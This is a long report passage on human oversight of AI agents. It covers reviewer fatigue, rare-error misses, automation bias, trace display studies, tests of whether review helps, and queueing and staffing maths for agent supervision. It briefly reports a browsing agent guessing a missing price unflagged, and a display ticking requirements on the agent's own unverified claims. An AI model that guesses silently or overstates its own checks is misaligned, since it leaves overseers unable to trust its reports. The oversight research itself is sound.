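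Researchers have long disagreed about whether tired observers become worse at detecting signals or less willing to report them. By the late 1970s, most studies suggested that observers raised their threshold for reporting, because they reported fewer real signals and fewer false ones. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to tell real signals from false ones, often declined too. Klein and Feltmate describe more recent doubts about that conclusion. They also suggest that observers may stop looking for a while, which would reduce both hits and false alarms and so look much like a higher threshold.

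The laboratory findings apply fairly well to approval prompts, because these arrive in a steady stream and nearly all of them are harmless. The same work found that people detect a smaller share of signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. An agent that works faster could therefore make its operator less accurate without itself making errors more often. The findings apply less well to reviewing finished code. Some experiments with complex displays found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although people still missed signals throughout.

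### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even fresh, attentive people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

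The effect can be even larger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, a problem that Wolfe's comparison largely avoids.

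Much of this seems to come from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of airport screening research, reports that when targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. They look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of the misses to wandering attention, based on tests of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials.

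Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, mostly without success. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, when they were filmed, and when they were shown which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Making targets less rare has worked. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search among similar shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a T among 250 real ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Wolfe's earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets, had increased both detections and false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

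Planting errors can improve a reviewer's detection as well as measure it, but the benefit appears to be narrow. When Becker and colleagues used two different targets, detection improved mainly for the one they planted more often. A firm that plants only rounding errors may therefore mainly improve its reviewers' detection of rounding errors. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

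Airports already plant targets routinely. In many countries, screening machines add an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and notify the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must undergo retraining.

Planting errors also complicates the measurement. If the invented firm planted all 92 errors in one day's work, serious errors would make up 35% of the queue instead of 5%, and the reviewers would probably do far better than usual. Planting four a day for 23 working days would raise the share only to about 7%. The firm would still be measuring reviewers who know that somebody plants errors, so it should keep planting them after the measurement ends.

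### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike fatigue, it can affect someone on the first case of the morning. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment from the research programme that named it. Eighty students flew simulated missions, tracking a moving target, reading gauges and responding to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

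On six occasions the aid failed to give an alert when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that conflicted with the gauge readings, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those six recommendations.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They estimated that it notified them of about 81% of events, when the real figure was 94%, so too much trust doesn't seem to explain their reliance. Warning users that an agent makes mistakes, as most AI products now do, may therefore have very little effect. Despite automation bias, students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for students without it.

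Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to about 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than a hospital would accept, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size in practice.

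Code can pass its tests and still contain faults that a reviewer needs to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. Participants used a coding agent to write a Python function, and the researchers sometimes made it produce faulty code. In one condition, the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. In another, the checks passed, and participants could find the fault only by reading the code or running it on their own inputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that people in a 36-person study of this kind felt confident while missing faults that the checks hadn't flagged, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could have exposed the fault.

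### A better agent can have a worse reviewer

Together, these findings imply that improving an agent can lower its reviewer's catch rate. Serious errors become rarer, so the reviewer expects fewer and looks less carefully. A long record of good work encourages people to defer, which is why the mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to catch, since developers fix the obvious failures first.

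Suppose the invented firm buys an agent that makes a tenth as many serious errors, one a day instead of ten. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, 0.4 errors a day would get through. If it fell to 30%, 0.7 would. Both are far better than the old figure of four, so the firm should still buy the agent. But at the 30% rate, reviewers who used to stop six errors a day would stop about two a week, for the same 50 hours of daily reading.

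The 30% is a guess, and no study has yet followed the same reviewers through a large improvement in an agent. Wolfe's results suggest that such a drop is plausible, though in his task misses quadrupled only when targets became 50 times rarer. A catch rate measured with one agent may not hold for a better one, so a firm that measured 60% with last year's agent should measure again with the new one.

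### What changing the display did

If reviewers miss errors because the errors are hard to see, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which Microsoft researchers tested this with 12 people each. They used a web-browsing agent that leaves a trace, a record of its steps and reasoning with screenshots.

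In the first study, employees of a large technology firm gave the agent several jobs at once and checked the results using its standard trace. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

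For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation version was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

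The flowchart may have done poorly because it shows the agent's process but hides how well the agent carried out each step. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. But each display had only two wrong answers to find, and these differed between displays. With about 23 judgments per display, each percentage has a margin of error of around 20 points.

The third study put the specification into a fuller interface, with coloured marks for each requirement and links back to the trace, and tested it against the standard display on 12 new participants. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Their confidence rose most when they accepted an incorrect answer, from 3.6 to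 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was wrong, so a reviewer who trusted the ticks was relying on the agent's assessment of its own work.

Effort may explain the difference between the second and third studies. People found the most errors with the specification, but they also spent longest on it, averaging 542 seconds on a wrong answer against 294 with the citations. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four with the flowchart and two with the citations. In the third study, the interface made checking quicker, and accuracy barely improved, if at all. Participants there could also use the browser, and many redid the task themselves under both displays, which may have reduced the difference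 between them.

Listing requirements and assumptions looks promising, but the samples are too small to establish its advantage. The increase in confidence suggests that asking reviewers which version they prefer is a risky way to choose review software. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in its catch rate from 60% to 70% with a new display, a firm would need about 350 planted errors under each display.

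## Testing whether human review improves the result

A reviewer who catches errors can still make the work worse by changing things that were right. Suppose the agent's refund fix rounds half-cents to the nearest even cent, so that 2.5 cents becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The reviewer mistakes this for a bug and has the agent round every half-cent up. But finance had asked for even rounding, because always rounding half-cents up makes the shop overpay slightly across thousands of refunds. The reviewer's change appears in the log as a corrected fault, even though it made the refunds wrong.

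A catch rate doesn't measure this kind of damage. A false alarm rate comes closer, but it counts every mistaken objection, including the many that only waste time.

### The condition for review to help

Review reduces the number of wrong outputs only if

error rate × share corrected > (1 − error rate) × share spoiled

The share corrected is the share of wrong outputs that are right after review. It can be lower than the catch rate, since a reviewer may spot one fault and introduce another while fixing it. The share spoiled is the share of right outputs that are wrong after review.

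The invented firm produces 200 outputs a day, and 5% of them, or ten, contain a serious error. If reviewers correct 60% of the faulty outputs but spoil 4% of the sound ones, they fix six a day and break an average of 7.6. Customers then get 11.6 faulty outputs a day instead of the ten they would get without review, and the review costs the firm $4,500 a day. To break even on errors, before counting anyone's pay, the reviewers would have to spoil no more than about 3.2% of sound outputs.

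The 4% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. A reviewer with a false alarm rate of 10% wrongly objects to 19 sound outputs a day. If 7.6 of those are spoiled, two in five of the mistaken objections make the output worse.

The condition gets harder to meet as agents improve. If serious errors fall from ten a day to one and the reviewer still corrects 60% of them, review does net harm once the reviewer spoils more than 0.3% of sound outputs.

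Mistakes also differ in cost, so each side of the condition needs to be multiplied by the cost of that kind of mistake. If a missed error costs $2,000 but a spoiled output is only a clumsy paragraph that costs $500, the same reviewers prevent $12,000 of damage a day and cause $3,800.

Few studies report how many wrong answers people correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest counts, although in that study the AI advised people rather than having its work reviewed by them. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw the answer and sources of an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, and could then change their own answers. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong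 ones (4.4%). Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

The second look helped because 29% of the first answers were wrong. If it corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates on work with a 5% error rate, it would do harm, fixing 2.6% of all answers and spoiling 4.2%. It would break even at an error rate of about 8%. The rates would probably change on work with so few errors, but not necessarily in the reviewer's favour.

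Physicians gave up correct answers mostly when the assistant was wrong and they thought one of its sources supported it. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the assistant. A reviewer of agents' work faces the same risk whenever a wrong output comes with references.

### A trial with three arms

To find out whether review helps, a firm needs to compare the agent alone, a person alone, and a person working with the agent's output. Many studies leave out the agent alone. The dermatology study's counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), more often than physicians were after seeing its answer. The headline figures don't show this because they compare physicians before and after seeing the answer, which makes the physician and assistant together look like the best option.

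The firm should randomly assign tasks to the three arms and decide beforehand what counts as a correct output. The graders should not know which arm an output came from, because they may grade it more leniently if they know a colleague approved it.

A firm that already has reviewers can compare the agent alone with the agent plus review with little extra work. It saves a copy of each output before review and compares it with the reviewed version. Graders need to look only at the outputs that review changed, since the rest are identical. At the rates assumed above, measuring the net effect of review to within one percentage point takes about 2,600 outputs, or 13 days' work, and reviewers would object to roughly 330 of them. Even a trial this size would probably miss an error that occurs once in ten thousand outputs, so planted errors are still useful for testing whether reviewers catch rare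 errors.

The person-alone arm takes more effort because someone has to do the work from scratch. It is still worth running on a small scale, because whether the person or the AI does better alone predicts much of what happens when they work together.

### Merali's experiment with 13 models

The best-known result of this kind, from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), concerns what happens as the AI gets better. In a preregistered experiment, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, either unaided or with one of 13 models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experts graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants were paid $15 per task, or $30 if the grade was 5 or higher.

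For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the experts grade what the models produced by themselves. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 unaided and about 4.3 with an AI model, and it made almost no difference which model they had.

The person added nearly a point when working with a weak model whose own answers scored about 3.5. With a strong model that scored between 5 and 6 on its own, the final work was roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points worse than the model's answers. Merali concludes that people can improve output that is only slightly better than their own, but lower the quality of much better output towards their own level.

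There are reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Most participants came from the recruitment site Prolific. They had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants, but they were doing half-hour tasks for strangers and didn't risk losing a client. The flat line is also weak evidence that no slope exists, because it is based on only 13 noisy model averages, and one or two unusual models could tilt it.

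The experiment also didn't test why the grades stayed flat. The AI-only answers were the models' direct responses to the task, whereas participants wrote their own prompts in a chat window, so someone with a strong model may never have seen an answer worth a 6. Pay per task also rewarded speed, and participants finished faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of progress. They may have used better models to save time instead of improving their answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average grade of 4.3 was below the grade that earned the bonus.

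In a supervision chain, these participants would be more like operators than reviewers. A reviewer starts from the finished output, so the problem would seriously affect review if it came from the editing, but not if it came from the prompting.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke logs from 869 sessions in which people revised abstracts of computer science papers, some written by the papers' authors and some by AI. The editors earned more if expert reviewers accepted the result. Editing made the AI abstracts more concise but less clear about who did what, and overall the revisions did not improve quality. Scores tended to rise when editors changed the weakest passages and fall when they changed the strongest.

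This looks like Merali's pattern on a smaller scale, but part of it may be a statistical artefact. Almost any change to a passage, even a random one, will tend to lower an unusually high score. The scores also came from 25 automatic measures of language, not from readers, so an editor who removed a false claim would have got no credit for it.

Editors with a master's degree or higher restructured less and swapped more words when they knew that AI had written an abstract. Reviewers of an agent's work always know where it came from, so they may make superficial changes when the structure needs attention.

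### Whether the person or the AI is better at the task

Merali's experiment is one of many, and the others have produced conflicting results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots. The paper compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

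People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because in a small experiment the better performer may have scored higher partly by luck.

The average also conceals an important split. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows this with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks:

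| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. On the bird task, people corrected far more of its answers than they made wrong. They were barely better than chance at judging the hotel reviews, and their changes there made the results less accurate overall. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis would explain why a bad reviewer can produce worse results than one who approves everything.

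The type of task also mattered. Pairing reduced performance on tasks that involved choosing between set options (g = −0.27) and may have improved it on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19, though there were too few results to rule out no effect). Approving or rejecting an agent's output is a choice between set options.

In a second analysis, published in October 2026 and covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, but the second figure comes from the 54 experiments that had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Pairs did better when the person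 and the AI handled different parts of a task, but experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Doctors fit the pattern as well. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomized study in which 101 US physicians wrote management plans for real patients' cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. If they had included them, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI, so the physicians did have something to add.

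The order in which the human and the AI work may affect the result. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together beat either alone, but only when ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctor gave the second opinion, as a reviewer would. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reports less encouraging results from a 2026 trial of both orders. Both improved on conventional resources, but collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone.

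### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

A radiology experiment gives the most detailed account of how people go wrong when they combine an AI's judgement with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image only, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. Although the current version of the paper is from August 2026, the AI was an image classifier from 2019, much older than today's agents. A trial registry entry for part of the work, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), dates that part to the first half of 2022.

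Some of the radiologists read the same patient under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier one. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct reading.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a perfect reasoner who combined its predictions with theirs would have done better still. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their accuracy didn't improve. It rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

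Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight. That mistake alone can't make anyone worse off, because a person who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Second, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image, and this can move a person in the wrong direction. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

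A code reviewer can easily count the same evidence twice. The reviewer reads a change and finds it plausible, then reads the agent's explanation and feels more certain, even though the explanation is based on the same lines of code.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, because of these mistakes, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who could. If missing a diagnosis was treated as harmful enough, radiologists took part in about half of the cases. The radiologists had to combine the AI's probability with their own, which is not quite the same as checking a finished report. But the result is still evidence against the usual design, in which a person reviews everything the AI produces.

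Radiology also shows that whether human review improves the result can depend on which mistakes matter most. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a dangerous bowel blockage in children's X-rays. With AI help they found 48% of the cases, while the AI alone found 82%. But they correctly cleared 93% of the children without a blockage, compared with 82% for the AI alone. The AI alone would be preferable if the main concern is missing a sick child, but the radiologists might be preferable if it is needless follow-up.

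### Where people add something

In the radiology experiment, the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' standard, while the AI's predictions did not bring them closer. The AI had seen only the image, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked. A reviewer has the same advantage when he knows how finance wants gift cards rounded and the agent doesn't.

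A reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't has an advantage only until the agent gets that information. Hospitals have legal and practical reasons for not putting patients' histories into a training set, but a shop has no such reason to keep its rounding policy in one person's head. Once someone adds the policy to the agent's instructions, the reviewer needs to know something else that the agent doesn't to keep an advantage.

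People can also help when their mistakes differ from the AI's. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), an AI model became more accurate with radiologists' support, and its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients. The two missed partly different things, so counting a finding from either one caught more disease but also raised more false alarms.

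The experiments provide much less evidence about work with unclear goals, because researchers give people and AI the same question and grade the answers against a standard set in advance. A reviewer at a firm often has to work out what the question should have been. Nobody had decided how the refund fix should treat gift cards until the reviewer asked, and an experiment that began with a complete specification would have left him nothing to contribute. The finding that people add little to a strong AI therefore applies best to work with a clear brief.

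People also seem to contribute more to early choices than to late ones. According to the Anthropic figures in the previous section, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. A plan raises questions that the user is well placed to answer, such as whether the tax module should change at all. A permission request usually concerns one command, and when that command was dangerous, most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study approved it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't yet carried it out.

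When a user rejects an agent's plan, the rejection doesn't prove that the user was right. The user may have misread a good plan or replaced it with a worse one. It can be hard to tell even afterwards, as a study of hospital scans shows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as they read more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs with the help of an approved AI tool. Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days of such a diagnosis, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been false alarms, but in other patients the clot may have been real and cleared with treatment.

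A firm can test its rejections more directly when the work is done by agents, because an agent can do the same job twice. For a random tenth of the plans that operators reject, the firm could have the agent carry out both the original and the revised plan on separate copies of the code. Graders would then judge which result is better without knowing which plan produced it. This works when the goal is written down. If only the operator knows the goal, the operator has to grade the results, and will usually recognise which one came from the plan they rejected.

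## Working out how much one person can oversee

A reviewer who improves the work when they have 15 minutes for each output may not improve it when they have five. So before a firm decides how many agents to run, it needs to know its span of oversight, the number of agents one person can oversee without the checking getting worse.

### A formula from robot operators

Researchers who study people controlling several robots at once, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a simple formula for a first estimate:

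span = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs its operator, and attention time is how long the operator then spends on it. If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention, the operator's span is 30 ÷ 6 + 1, or six agents, because the operator has time to deal with five others while that agent runs.

Six agents is the upper limit. Each needs six minutes of the operator's attention in every 36-minute cycle, so six agents take up all of the operator's time, and the arrangement works only if they finish one at a time, six minutes apart. If running times and attention times vary widely around the same averages, then by standard queueing theory an agent waits an average of about eight and a half minutes for the operator. The six agents then complete about eight runs an hour instead of ten. With four agents, the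 average wait falls to about four minutes.

A waiting agent costs very little, so a firm may run more agents than the formula allows. The operator then always has several agents waiting, and the easiest way to clear them is to check each one less thoroughly. According to the formula, an operator who spends three minutes on each agent instead of six has a span of 11, but the formula doesn't account for what the operator misses in the shorter check.

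To find how many agents one operator can oversee without that loss of quality, the firm could plant errors in the agents' work while operators run four, six and eight agents, and see where the catch rate starts to fall. Detecting a drop from 60% to 40% takes just under 100 planted errors at each load, and smaller drops take many more.

### Why longer runs add little

An agent's work over four hours usually leaves much more to check than its work over half an hour, so better agents may not let one person oversee dozens. The formula gives a span of 41 for an agent that can work for four hours only if it still needs just six minutes of the person's time.

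Suppose the operator needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, plus four minutes of checking for every half-hour of its work:

| Agent runs for | Attention it needs | Span |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 7 |
| 4 hours | 34 minutes | 8 |
| 8 hours | 66 minutes | 8 |

The span never passes 8.5, however long the runs get, because longer runs save only the two minutes spent remembering. The firm can raise this limit only by reducing the checking that each hour of work needs. If automatic tests halved that checking, the limit would rise to 16.

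The time needed to check an agent's work isn't strictly proportional to how long the agent ran. An agent that spends three hours running tests and then changes two lines leaves little to read, while one that edits nine files in forty minutes leaves a lot. Long tasks can also need disproportionately more checking, since an early mistake affects everything built on it. A firm should therefore measure how long its own operators take to check tasks of different lengths before it relies on the formula.

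### How often agents still need a person

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its researchers' agents had needed help over the previous six months. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The November figures are better. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, double the share in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The researchers were also delegating a different mix of tasks by October, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better which tasks to delegate.

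These shares show roughly how longer tasks affect an operator's day. If work that would take a person 30 hours is split into ten three-hour tasks, about five would fail or need help, compared with about three if it is split into five six-hour tasks. Longer tasks therefore interrupt the operator less often for the same amount of work, but each interruption probably takes longer because there is more to sort out. These figures don't account for the time spent checking the tasks that succeeded.

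OpenAI's researchers already run several agents each. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By the November report the average was 5.7 per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

The figures don't show that one person can oversee about six agents. Agents can run overnight, so two running around the clock could fill 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours. The September report's counts of simultaneous agents also include subagents, which other agents start and the researcher may never look at. Most importantly, the figures measure how long agents ran, not what share of their errors the people overseeing them caught. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the study still complained of "AI slop".

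### Why a busy reviewer has a long queue

An operator can decide not to start another agent, but a reviewer has to take whatever arrives. Suppose a reviewer at the invented firm handles four outputs an hour. If outputs arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard formula for a single queue is

average time from arrival to finished review = 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

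| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours | 9 |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 39 |

The reviewer's work grows by 30% between the first row and the last, but the delay grows tenfold, because a reviewer can't save up free time. If nothing arrives between ten and half past, the reviewer can't use that half-hour on the six outputs that arrive together at eleven. A reviewer with a quarter of the day spare soon catches up after a burst, but one with only a fortieth spare usually hasn't caught up when the next burst arrives.

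At four or more arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows without limit. The ten-hour figure is a long-run average, so a newly overloaded team's queue may grow for weeks before it settles, and the team may mistake this growth for a temporary backlog.

Making outputs more alike shortens the delay. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average time from submission to completed review at 3.9 arrivals an hour would be about five hours instead of ten. A firm can make review times more uniform by having agents submit smaller changes, although the delay still rises steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity.

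The reviewer can shorten the queue much more quickly by spending ten minutes on each output instead of 15. That raises capacity to six an hour and, with 3.9 outputs arriving an hour, cuts the average time from ten hours to under half an hour. A manager who monitors only delays would see a great improvement, even if the reviewer were missing more errors. A firm should therefore measure catch rates and queue times together, and be suspicious when a long queue disappears without anyone having hired a reviewer or slowed the agents.

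### Staffing the invented firm

The firm's 200 outputs a day take 50 hours to review. Seven people could do this only by reading for more than seven hours each, leaving no time for colleagues' questions or for the breaks that limit the decline in detection during a session. If each person reads for six hours, which is still demanding, the firm needs nine people.

Nine reviewers have 54 hours of reading time a day for 50 hours of work, so they are busy for 93% of that time. If one is ill, the other eight have only 48 hours, and the backlog grows by eight outputs a day.

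How the firm shares out the work matters a lot at this level. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the formula gives an average of about 3.4 hours from arrival to finished review. If all nine share one queue, the average falls to about half an hour, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has work waiting. But a shared queue works only if any reviewer can judge any output. If only one reviewer knows how finance wants gift cards rounded, changes to gift cards must still wait for that person.

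The calculation also assumes that each output needs only one review. A reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors and wrongly objects to 10% of sound outputs sends back about 25 outputs a day. Only six of those contain real errors, so most of the extra reviewing comes from false alarms. If every corrected version needs another full review, the load rises to more than 56 hours a day, and nine people can no longer keep up. If checking a correction takes only five minutes, the load is about 52 hours, which nine people can just manage.

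The number of agents an operator can run may also not show how much work goes to reviewers. One operator running six agents, each on a 36-minute cycle, can produce up to ten outputs an hour, or 60 in a six-hour day. Reading those carefully takes 15 hours, which is a full day's work for two and a half reviewers. If better agents let the operator run ten at a time, the firm would need more reviewers, unless each output also became quicker to check.

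### What overload does to people

Queueing theory treats a reviewer as equally good at any load. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts after Conversion to a Commercial Electronic Health Record* (Adam Wright and colleagues, 2018) is often cited as evidence that people's performance depends on their load. In this hospital study, alerts about dangerous combinations of medicines increased sixfold after a change of software, and the share of the most severe alerts that clinicians accepted fell from 100% to 8.4%.

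The number of alerts was probably not the main cause of this steep fall. When the hospital later switched off the least severe alerts and cut the total by about half, acceptance of the most severe ones rose by only a few percentage points. Wright and colleagues concluded that how the new alerts fitted into the work probably mattered more, including when they appeared and how poorly they distinguished severe warnings from minor ones. The old system's acceptance rate of exactly 100% also suggests that it left clinicians little choice. Similarly, a firm that reduces the number of approval requests from its agents may not restore people's attention if a request to delete a database still looks the same as a request to read a file.

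Evidence on how overseeing AI affects people's mental state is thinner. A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers, published in March 2026, linked close oversight of AI with greater mental fatigue. The workers reported their own fatigue, and the correlation doesn't show that oversight caused it. For example, firms may ask people who already have demanding jobs to oversee AI.

Longer hours can hide an excessive workload for a while. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track their software engineering. The engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but the report also found indications that AI can lengthen working hours. If reviewers keep up only by working evenings, a firm that calculates their capacity from a busy month will set it too high.

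### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

If human attention is the limit, much faster coding should produce only slightly more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports this pattern among developers using all three generations of AI tools, who made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The paper summarises this with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort.

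An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, people need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, if human effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI output, a cost-minimising firm reduces its ratio of human effort to AI output by only about 0.25%. Agents can therefore do little to replace the human work that follows theirs.

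In the study's model, software passes through stages, and each stage combines the output of the previous one with new effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly the next stage initially depends on the earlier one. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, a 1% increase in code at first raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. Larger increases give these results:

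| Growth in the agents' output | Growth at the next stage if σ = 0.25 | Growth at the next stage if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 21% | 41% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 216% |
| Unlimited | 26% | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the agents' output yields most of the gain possible without more human effort. Once the agents' output has grown tenfold, doubling the human effort would almost double the next stage's output. On this model, a firm whose agents already produce plenty of code gains far more from another hour of human work than from a faster agent.

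The model assumes that, short of full automation, AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, so it can't show that the human work in question is review or that the review was necessary. It also holds human effort fixed at each later stage, whereas a real firm can move developers from writing to reviewing. The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the pattern of gains across all the stages.

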